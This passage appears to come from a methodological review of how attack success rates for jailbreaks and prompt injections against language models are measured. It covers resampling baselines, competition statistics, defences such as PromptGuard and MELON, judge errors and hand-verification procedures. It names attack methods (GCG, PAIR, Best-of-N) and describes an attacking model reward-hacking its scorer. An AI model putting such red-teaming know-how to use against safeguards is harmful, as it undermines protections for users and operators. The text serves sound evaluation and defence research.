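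A new attack's best-of-k success rate should therefore have to beat the rate from sampling k responses to the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a harder baseline, Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes a random change to the prompt before each attempt.

However, different judges produced the 0.83 and the 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses, but that level of agreement may not be enough to settle a difference of five points. When Feng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts per request on Llama 3.1 8B with the random-change attack, one judge gave a rate of 97.6% and another 88.0%. The figures therefore cannot show whether the best jailbreak beats resampling. The gap of over 20 points between resampling and most of the other jailbreaks is harder to explain by the choice of judge, though a very lenient judge could produce it.

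The high temperature is another reason for caution. Beyer and colleagues also resampled unmodified requests, up to 1,000 times each on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that success peaked near temperature 1.0, then dropped sharply at higher temperatures because the text became incoherent. They used the StrongREJECT judge, which gives vague or garbled answers little credit. A judge that more often counts garbled text as a success could have inflated the 0.83, although the two experiments also used different models and requests.

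### Attacks that make use of sampling

Beyer and colleagues then added resampling to five existing attacks, including GCG and PAIR, without changing how the attacks search for prompts. The standard evaluation judges one response after the search ends, whereas they sampled many responses at temperature 0.7. They tested 100 HarmBench requests on four small open-weight models. With the same computation, resampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Matching the original success rate sometimes took only a hundredth of the computation, because a shorter search was enough.

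The table gives GCG's success rate against each model after 250 steps of search. Two of the models have a defence. "Deep alignment" trains a model to resume refusing even after it has begun to comply, and Circuit Breakers is another training method meant to prevent harmful output.

| Model | One response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B with deep alignment | 4% | 52% |
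| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response but less safe with 50. The two defended models look almost equally robust with one response, but with 50 the attack succeeds nearly five times as often on the model with deep alignment. Part of that difference may arise because the underlying models are from different generations. The 11% attack success rate also doesn't show that Circuit Breakers is secure, since Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench with an attack adapted to that defence.

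Beyer and colleagues also tested whether the searches were finding better prompts by measuring how well the prompt from each step worked compared with the first. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently. AutoDAN, another of the attacks, starts from handwritten templates that already worked well on two of the models, which left little room for improvement. An attack that tries a new prompt at each step also gets a new response at each step, so some of its success may come from repeated attempts rather than better prompts.

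GCG passes the resampling test on Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 79% of requests with 50 responses, whereas resampling the unmodified request succeeded on 46% with 50 responses and 65% with 1,000. This baseline is much weaker than the 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat, so researchers need to measure it for each combination of model, requests and judge.

### Rates per submission in human competitions

In competitions, people choose how often to try and which targets to attack, so organisers often report the share of attempts that succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents violate their policies. Around 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The paper also uses a subset of the attacks to report a success rate for each target behaviour. By that measure, the rate came close to 100% for most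 models within ten queries.

The attack success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which participants could test an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After duplicates were removed, there were 271,588 tests, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% per test but 12.8% per submission, because participants tended to submit attacks that seemed to have worked. The paper reports the rate per test, which was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of the 13 models. Participants still achieved 13 of the 37 goals (35%) against that model.

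Nasr and colleagues compared systems with and without a defence by their attack success rate per submission. For each of five defences, they ran one scenario (a user's task and an attacker's goal) as two challenges, one with the defence and one without. Participants saw the models under pseudonyms and did not know that a defence might be in place. The table shows one model for each defence.

| Defence | Model | Success per submission, no defence | Success per submission, with defence |
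|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a filter for injected instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI, another such filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted data so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | Grok 4 | 14.3% | 7.8% |
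| MELON, which reruns the model on a different task to expose injected actions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

In 17 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the attack success rate was higher with the defence than without it. With PromptGuard, the measured rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash more than doubled. For a fixed set of submissions, a filter should only be able to remove successes, because an injection that passes it reaches the same model as before and an injection that it blocks fails. The rise must therefore come mainly from differences between the submissions in the two challenges.

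The overall attack success rate can rise even when a defence makes experts less successful, if experts make a larger share of the submissions. Suppose an expert succeeds with 60% of submissions when there is no defence and 50% when there is one, while beginners never succeed. If the expert makes 100 of the 1,000 submissions in the undefended challenge and 300 of the 1,000 in the defended one, the overall rate rises from 6% to 15%.

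Nasr and colleagues note that submissions vary partly because participants ranged from highly skilled to inexperienced, and some may have used a script to send large numbers of weak attacks. The prizes probably mattered too. The shortest successful prompt in each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of an attack that already worked. One discovery could then count as dozens of successes, or as dozens of failures if the trimmed versions no longer worked.

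The same problem affects low rates. MELON's 0.4% doesn't show that it is the best of the five defences, because it was tested in a different scenario and on a different mix of submissions from the other four. Participants produced 69 successful injections against it.

Counting goals removes the distortion from repeated submissions, but the evaluator must still state whose attempts the success rate includes. Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with an automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, so the participants' collective success rate was 100%. The best individual among those who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%, and the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per combination. The collective rate combines the attempts of possibly hundreds of people, while the search rate comes from a single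 run.

Success rates per input can be used to compare systems when every system receives the same inputs. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on the competing models, omitting some image-based attacks for models that could not process images. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the weakest in the contest, but its rate in the rerun was 45%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL. However, most of these attacks had originally succeeded against the less robust models, so the set is better for detecting similar weaknesses than for finding new ones.

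### What to report with a success rate

A report should state the number of attempts, k, and what counts as one. Ten attempts might mean ten prompts with one response each, or one prompt with ten responses. A filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block it all ten times, whereas ten different prompts give it ten chances to fail.

The stopping rule affects any rate that has attempts in the denominator. In the earlier example, the attack always succeeds on 20 goals and never succeeds on the other 80. With a limit of ten attempts per goal, an attacker who always makes all ten succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts, or 20%. An attacker who stops working on a goal after the first success succeeds in 20 of 820, or 2.4%. The best-of-10 rate is 20% in both cases.

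Evaluators who make more than k attempts can use the extra ones to estimate the best-of-k rate more accurately. If m attempts at a goal produced c successes, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over the goals gives an unbiased estimate of the best-of-k rate. For example, if one of ten attempts worked, five attempts picked at random would include it half the time. Inserting the observed 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives only 41%, and on average this shortcut is too low. Feng and colleagues, who take the formula from work on code generation, note that it works only when k is no larger than m. Going further requires assumptions about how p varies between goals.

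Queries and computation need separate figures, because an attack such as GCG may submit only one prompt for judging after a very long search. Beyer and colleagues count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps, so that the result doesn't depend on the hardware. When they compare models, they also divide by the number of parameters, since each step of an attack takes less computation on a small model.

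The average number of queries needed for a success can mislead if it leaves out the failures. Against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, Nasr and colleagues' search achieved 75% of goals, and the successful attacks took a median of 58 queries. With Prompt Sandwiching, it achieved 69%, and the median fell to 38. The defence may seem to have sped up the attack only because some of the slower goals failed and dropped out of the calculation.

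Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts avoids most of these problems, because readers can look up the rate for the number of attempts that fits their threat model. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives several points on such a curve. VentureBeat reported that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, it was zero even after 200 attempts.

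Few developers publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. According to a VentureBeat comparison from mid-2026, Anthropic gave rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

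## Automated judges and their errors

Feng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, producing 159,000 responses from one attack on one model. That is too many to read by hand, so evaluators use an automated judge, a program or model that decides whether each response meets the success criterion. When the judge misapplies the criterion, the measured attack success rate can differ from the true rate.

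### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It takes almost no compute, but its results depend on the list of phrases. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers and found that researchers used different lists. It then tried nine matching rules on the same 50 responses to GCG attacks. People had labelled 31 of these (62%) as successes. The accuracy and recall figures imply that one rule would have given a success rate of 98% and another 0%. The list that gave 0% includes "Sure, here is a", a typical opening for a compliant answer, which may explain the result.

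A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give this one kind of verdict. HarmBench's classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, reads a description of the forbidden behaviour together with the response. The verdict depends on whether the classifier gives "Yes" or "No" the higher probability as its next word (Gao, 2026, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*). Classifiers built for a different task do less well at this one. In the test by Ran and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool raised no false alarms but found only 29% of the successful attacks. Newer versions aren't always better. Meta's Llama Guard judged about 90% of the responses correctly, and its successor about 70%.

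The third kind of judge is a general language model with written instructions that determine which criterion it applies. With one of the prompts that Ran and colleagues collected, the judge decides whether the response answers the question rather than refusing. With another, the judge sees only the response and decides whether it is harmful, so it cannot tell whether the response is related to the request.

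More recent designs divide the task into parts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes JADES, which splits the request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the response that bear on each, scores them and combines the scores. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the safety organisation FAR.AI uses three graders. One rates compliance, one rates relevance, and one estimates how much of a request-specific list of harmful details appears in the response. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores reach their thresholds. A general model used as a judge may refuse to process harmful text, so Mu used an "uncensored" one.

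For prompt injections, a program can often check whether the unauthorised action took place. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an assistant simulated e-mail, banking, travel and chat tools. Its check functions inspect the simulated environment afterwards to see, for example, whether an e-mail was sent or money moved, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, so the verdict does not depend on interpreting prose.

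Such checks can still be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants all of a user's unread e-mails. The check counts a success only if the attacker receives an exact copy of every one, so an assistant that forwards nine out of ten gets the same verdict as one that ignores the injection. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore adds a relaxed count that includes attempts at the harmful action with wrong or incomplete details. The checking programs can also contain mistakes. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), an audit of one benchmark for AI agents, identifies four classes of defect. In one class, the benchmark counts ordinary software errors and tasks the model was unable to do as failures caused by the defence.

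### How errors change the success rate

A judge's recall, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of successful attacks that it identifies. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Its precision is the share of its success verdicts that are correct.

Let α be the true probability that an attempt succeeds. The judge can report a success in two ways. Either the attack worked and the judge noticed, which has probability TPR·α, or the attack failed and the judge counted it anyway, which has probability FPR·(1 − α). Adding them gives the rate that the evaluator should expect to measure:

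expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

This holds for the one-shot rate and assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every request. Chouldechova and colleagues use it to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores. In their example, half of all attempts succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The table shows the results for 100 responses from each system.

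| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Judge's recall | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Real successes counted | 38 | 45 |
| Failures counted as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System A appears 14 points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems. The judge is equally accurate on both, so checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

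Written as FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α, the formula shows that the expected rate can't fall below the false positive rate as long as the judge does better than guessing. If a judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and an attack truly succeeds half the time against an undefended system, the missed successes and false alarms cancel out and the judge reports 50%. If a defence then cuts the true rate to 5%, the judge reports 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

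A judge's accuracy can depend on the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges, one rule-based and the other GPT-4, often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judges still differ by about 30% in the success rates they give for two small models.

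Errors can also vary between attacks. An attack that adds gibberish to the request may confuse the target model into producing odd text that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. Huang and colleagues, who introduced generation exploitation, found that their judge had flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, and they filtered these out.

### The "coin flip" study

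Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of labelled responses before anyone uses it to evaluate attacks. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that the results of these tests don't carry over to new attacks and new target models, because these produce text unlike the examples on which the judge was trained and tested.

They drew 100 forbidden behaviours at random from HarmBench and attacked four open-weight models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were:

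- plain requests, repeated many times;
- GCG;
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search;
- Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts per request;
- PAIR.

People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The labellers assessed whether the model had tried to comply, not whether the instructions it gave would work. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people through a labelling company for the rest. They checked 90 of the company's labels and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

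Measured against the labels, four judges (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) were barely more accurate than chance on average, at 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and target. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

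For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, a randomly chosen harmful response scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. No threshold can make such scores reliable, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the result.

#### How correction changes the ranking

Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack when success was measured by the judge alone, but it had the lowest success rate after correction.

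Multiplying by precision removes false positives but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed. The correction also suits only evaluations that stop at the first flagged response to each request. If the judge flags five responses to one request, and each has an independent 22% chance of being a real success, the chance that at least one is real is 71%. Best-of-N's fall to last place is therefore partly due to the stopping rule. The paper recommends that evaluators collect several flagged responses per request.

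#### How far the result reaches

To save effort, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out nearly all plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses: 900 refusals, 50 real successes and 50 failures that look like successes. A judge that classifies every refusal correctly and guesses on the rest scores about 95% on the full set. If StrongREJECT flags only the other 100 responses, the same judge scores 50% on the flagged set.

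The accuracy test used only 2,746 of the labelled responses, chosen so that half were harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. "Near chance" therefore describes the judges' performance on a balanced set of responses that had already passed one judge, not on everything a model produces under attack.

The paper's summary of the labels swaps two percentages. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts must be right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step up the scale. People therefore judged that 78% of the responses StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless.

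Even that doesn't imply that StrongREJECT often mistakes failures for successes. Suppose an attack truly succeeds in 0.3% of attempts, and a judge has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. About 79% of the responses it flags will be harmless, because failures outnumber successes by more than 300 to one. Best-of-N creates this kind of imbalance because it makes thousands of attempts per request.

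Part of the disagreement may also arise because the labellers looked for willingness to help, while some of the judges had been trained to detect unsafe content. The findings still matter for success rates, because plain refusals rarely affect the rate. It depends largely on the doubtful responses, where the four judges did badly.

### Better results on other data

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with other judges, including three small general models given a short yes-or-no rubric, and found the classifier far more reliable. The test used 596 responses, each labelled by three people. About 45% of the responses were harmful according to the majority of their labellers. The last column of the table gives the success rate that each judge would have reported, calculated from Gao's figures.

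| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a claim that attacks usually succeed or that they almost never do. High precision is not enough to make a judge reliable. Nearly everything Qwen2.5-7B flags is harmful, but it misses more than four-fifths of the real successes, which would make a defence look far more effective than it is.

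The comparison favours the classifier, because HarmBench's developers assembled these 596 responses to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the rubric, so different wording might have raised the general models' recall. All three models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how a stronger model would perform.

Mu tested six judging methods on two sets of labelled responses, using the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for the five methods that need a general model. On the first set, which had 400 responses, JADES was the most accurate at 92.3%, followed by the StrongREJECT rubric at 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier at 88.3%.

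The second set had 330 responses and no refusals, which made it closer to the conditions of the coin-flip study. JADES was still right 95.2% of the time, but only 73 of the responses were real successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. A simpler judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it flagged as successes were failures. These figures imply 30 false positives and 18 missed successes. Because such errors partly cancel out, a judge whose individual verdicts are often wrong can still give a tolerable overall success rate, in this case 26% against a true rate of 22%.

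These results conflict with the coin-flip study less than they seem to. Removing refusals leaves ordinary failures in the set, whereas Schwinn and colleagues kept only responses that had already convinced a judge, so the failures in their set were unusually deceptive. A judge's accuracy depends heavily on which responses it sorts, so an accuracy figure from one evaluation is weak evidence about another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to a response can also deceive a judge without altering how safe the response is.

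Judges can also miss successful attacks. Timm and colleagues compared FAR.AI's three-part judge with human labels on 600 responses from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed 33% in biology and 11% in cyber security, so part of any measured difference between the two subjects could come from the judge. For Gemini and Grok, the researchers picked about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, so these error rates don't apply directly to all attempts.

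The judge missed successes at similar rates for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%), and the researchers conclude that its errors don't affect comparisons between models. But its miss rate for Claude and GPT is unknown, because none of the 200 labelled responses from those models was a real success. Finding none in a random sample does suggest that successes were rare. The final test found hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks for the latest Grok and Gemini models and none for the latest Claude and GPT models, a gap that is hard to attribute to the judge's errors alone.

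### How repeated attempts collect false positives

A small false positive rate does little harm when each goal gets one attempt. It matters much more in a best-of-k evaluation, where a single positive verdict is enough to count the goal as achieved. If an attack never works and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − FPR)^k.

The chance that a judge wrongly records at least one success in k attempts follows the best-of-k formula, with the judge's false positive rate in place of the attack's chance of success. At a false positive rate of 1%, 100 attempts at each goal give a 63% chance of at least one false success, so an evaluator would report that a useless attack achieved most of its goals.

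| False positive rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99% |

In practice, a judge's errors tend to cluster on particular requests. A model may answer one request with the same short refusal every time, which the judge always scores correctly, and answer another with vague text that the judge often counts as a success. As with real successes, clustering lowers the share of goals counted as achieved, so the table is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Even so, a judge that seems accurate enough for single attempts may be useless when each goal is attempted a thousand times.

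A judge's false positives can still distort a comparison when every attack gets the same number of attempts. Suppose one attack fails by producing plain refusals and another by producing rambling text on the right subject. The judge will wrongly count more of the second attack's failures as successes, and the gap between the two attacks will grow with each extra attempt. The same errors can distort comparisons between defences. A defence that makes the model give evasive answers instead of refusing may appear to break under repeated attack even though it held.

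Judges tend to be wrong about the same responses, which limits how much it helps to have a second judge confirm each success. If their mistakes were independent, two judges that each wrongly flag 1% of failures would both flag the same failure only once in 10,000 failed attempts, and the chance of at least one false success in 100 such attempts would fall from 63% to 1%. But when Schwinn and colleagues looked at responses that three of their judges had got wrong, the remaining judge was right in as few as 17% of cases. On some behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. A vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. In the small test by Ran and colleagues, a vote among four judges was 76% accurate, while one of the four, Llama Guard, was 90% accurate alone.

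### How a search can exploit its scorer

Repeated sampling accumulates a judge's mistakes by chance, but an optimising attack can be steered towards them. Such an attack uses a scorer to rate its candidate prompts, and if some prompts score highly without achieving the attacker's goal, the search will favour them as readily as prompts that work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attack was supposed to make the defended model produce a target phrase instead of doing the user's task. The scorer measured the probability that the defended model assigned to that phrase, and the attacking model could choose both the phrase and the text around it. The attacking model soon learned to repeat one string many times. This made the target phrase very probable and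 raised the score, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. The high score reflected that general tendency and was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ.

This was possible because the attacker could choose the target phrase. With a fixed phrase, the score would have been closer to the real goal. Nasr and colleagues recommend designing scorers to match real success as closely as possible and looking at what the attack is doing as its score rises.

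Judging errors do the most damage when the same model guides the attack's search and judges the result, because the final verdict repeats any mistake the search has found. A separate judge may catch the mistake, unless it shares the scorer's weaknesses. The coin-flip study provides limited evidence of this problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored 64% at separating real from false successes for ordinary GCG, but 48%, slightly worse than guessing, for GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge's score in its search. This comparison covers only one judge and one target model, and other differences between the attacks could explain the result.

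Schwinn and colleagues also found that human ratings of harmfulness did not rise consistently as the searches went on. That may be partly because they labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so even the early ones would look fairly harmful.

Nasr and colleagues' attack on Circuit Breakers used the HarmBench classifier as part of its scorer. Gao's figures suggest that this classifier wrongly counts about 16% of failed attacks as successes, so a search guided by it could have found prompts that produced false positives without breaking the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule this out.

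## Checking success by hand

Researchers often answer doubts about an automated judge by saying they manually verified the results. "Manually verified" can refer to at least four procedures, which detect different errors.

| What people check | What they can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Every response that the judge counted as a success | How many of those successes are false | How many successes the judge missed |
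| A random sample of responses | The judge's error rates, within a margin, if the sample includes both verdicts | Which of the unread verdicts are wrong |
| A labelled set for validating the judge | The judge's accuracy on that set | Its accuracy on other attacks and models |
| Disputed verdicts only | Errors that someone noticed and had a reason to report | Errors that nobody challenged |

Nasr and colleagues used two of these. They checked all their attacks by hand, and human judges in their competition ruled on appeals where AgentDojo's checking programs had failed. Participants had reason to appeal only when the programs had wrongly recorded a failure, so the appeals would mostly have recovered missed successes.

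Which responses to check by hand depends on the claim. A researcher who reports breaking a defence mainly has to rule out false successes by reading every response that the judge counted as a success. A developer who reports that few attacks got through has to rule out missed successes by reading responses that the judge counted as failures.

### A sound procedure, step by step

1. Write down the success criterion before anyone labels a response, with rulings on hard cases such as a refusal followed by full instructions. Annotators then practise on a separate batch. In an audit by Gao, they had to pass such a round before starting.
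2. Draw responses at random from those the judge counted as successes and, separately, from those it counted as failures. Do this for each combination of attack and system, because the judge's error rates may differ between them.
3. Hide the attack, the defence and the judge's verdict from the annotators. They need the attacker's goal and the response, but not the attack prompt, since a string of gibberish would reveal the method. This blinding is imperfect, because a defence may have a recognisable stock refusal.
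4. Have at least two people label each response without seeing each other's answers.
5. Calculate their agreement from these original labels, before any discussion.
6. Settle the disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or through another person, and keep the original labels.
7. Publish the counts: how many responses came from each verdict, how many were real successes, and how many labels the annotators disagreed on. Readers can then recalculate the success rate themselves.

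### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of responses that two annotators label the same way. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people label 80 responses, each calls half of them successes, and they agree on 75. Then pₒ is 0.94, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.88.

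Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more annotators. Here pₒ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on a response, averaged over all responses, and pₑ is the sum of the squared share of each label. With three annotators and two labels, a unanimous response scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. If 185 of 200 responses are unanimous and 15 are split, pₒ is 0.95. Kappa is then 0.90 if half of all the labels are "success", but only 0.47 if 5% are, even though the annotators disagree on the same number of responses.

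Cohen's kappa is nearly useless when almost every item has the same label. Gao took harmful responses and added harmless text, such as a polite refusal, until automated judges changed their verdicts. Two annotators then judged whether 80 of the altered responses were still harmful. They agreed on 75, all of which they called harmful. These figures imply a kappa between −0.03 and 0, depending on which annotator gave each of the five dissenting labels. Annotators who call nearly everything harmful would agree about 94% of the time by chance, which leaves almost no room for agreement beyond chance, the quantity kappa measures.

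For this reason, Gao reported the raw agreement and the disputed cases instead. But raw agreement has the opposite weakness, since an annotator who called everything harmful without reading the items would also have scored well. Test items with known answers help check the annotators, and Gao's two recognised 12 of 12 and 11 of 12 harmful test items. Catching an annotator who labels everything harmful also requires harmless test items.

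When a defence is strong, nearly all the responses are refusals, so annotators can agree on most labels yet disagree about which attacks succeeded. If two annotators each label one of 100 responses a success, but choose different ones, they agree on 98% of the labels and on none of the successes. Evaluators can reveal this disagreement by publishing the number of responses with each combination of labels.

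### Three procedures compared

To choose a judge for JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts with their responses. Three experts labelled each pair, agreed about 95% of the time and settled the rest by majority vote. The researchers then added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and scored six candidate judges. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 each agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time, while a judge that searched for refusal phrases agreed 56% of the time.

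The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged many of the harmless examples, which substantially raised its false positive rate. The rate was 26.8% on the full set, against about 16% in Gao's test on other data. Of the set's 200 jailbreak prompts, 160 were developed on Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak, so the set is better evidence about judging Vicuna's answers than about judging the evasive replies of a well-defended model. To guard against attacks that exploit the judge, Chao and colleagues barred entrants from using it in their attacks or defences and reserved the right to check submissions by hand.

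Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, validated the judge for an attack that unfolds over a whole conversation. Two doctoral students in cyber security labelled 300 randomly drawn conversations as no violation, a violation or a severe violation, and resolved their disagreements through discussion. Discarding conversations with a broken format left 279. Cohen's kappa was 0.73 for the distinction between no violation and any violation. The researchers combined the two upper grades because the boundary between them is subjective, but the reported attack success rate depends on that boundary because it counts only severe violations.

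They estimate that the judge wrongly flags about 12% of conversations without a violation and misses about 15% of those with one, and that the resulting error in the success rate is about 2.5 percentage points. The formula for a judge's expected success rate implies a larger error. With those error rates, the judge would report about 70% for an attack that truly succeeded 80% of the time. Even a 2.5-point error is larger than some of the differences in the results, where the new attack beats its closest rival by one point or not at all.

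The largest of the three collections comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024). Their nine attacks on three models produced 199,427 responses, so they labelled a random 1,068 by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier reached 92% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for GPT-4. They then checked another random sample by hand, but do not report its size or result.

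A sample of 1,068 responses is large enough to estimate one overall percentage to within three points, but it gives little information about each attack. One of the nine attacks produced only 900 of the responses, so a random sample would include about five of those 900.

The classifier's remaining errors matter because Xu and colleagues counted a question as answered if any response to it was labelled a success. Against Llama 2, a collection of jailbreak templates produced 385 responses to each of 60 questions, or 23,100 in total. The classifier labelled 767 of these as successes, spread over 50 questions, for a success rate of 83%. If it mislabelled 1% of failures, more than 200 of the 767 would be false positives. Reading all 767 would have taken less work than labelling the original sample, and would have shown how many of the 50 questions had a real success.

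### Correcting a success rate

Hand labels can also correct the success rate. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 responses as successes. People then check a random 100 of the flagged responses and a random 100 of the others.

| | Responses | Checked | Real successes found | Estimated real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 240 |

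The raw success rate is 20%. Multiplying it by the judge's precision of 80%, as Gao recommends for judges that flag too much, gives 16%. Using both samples gives 24%. Correcting for precision alone makes the estimate worse here because the judge missed 80 successes and wrongly counted only 40.

Checking more of the flagged responses doesn't show how many unflagged ones succeeded. If people read all 200 flagged responses out of 1,000 and found 160 real successes, the other 800 could contain anywhere from 0 to 800 more, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of this kind. Verification bias is the distortion that arises when an automatic score determines which items people check.

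The general method is to divide the responses into groups, check a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of the group:

estimated rate = Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ,

where πⱼ is group j's share of all responses and pⱼ is the share of its checked responses that were real successes. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the judge only sorts the responses into groups and people do the counting. A better judge makes the estimate more precise.

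If group j has Nⱼ responses and people check nⱼ of them, the estimated variance is

Σⱼ πⱼ² (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (nⱼ − 1).

The term (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) is zero when people have read the whole group. The square root of the sum is the standard error, which is 2.3 percentage points in the example. The 95% confidence interval, about 19% to 29%, includes the raw rate of 20% but not the 16% obtained by correcting for precision alone. The interval applies only to these 1,000 responses, and a claim about other goals would be more uncertain.

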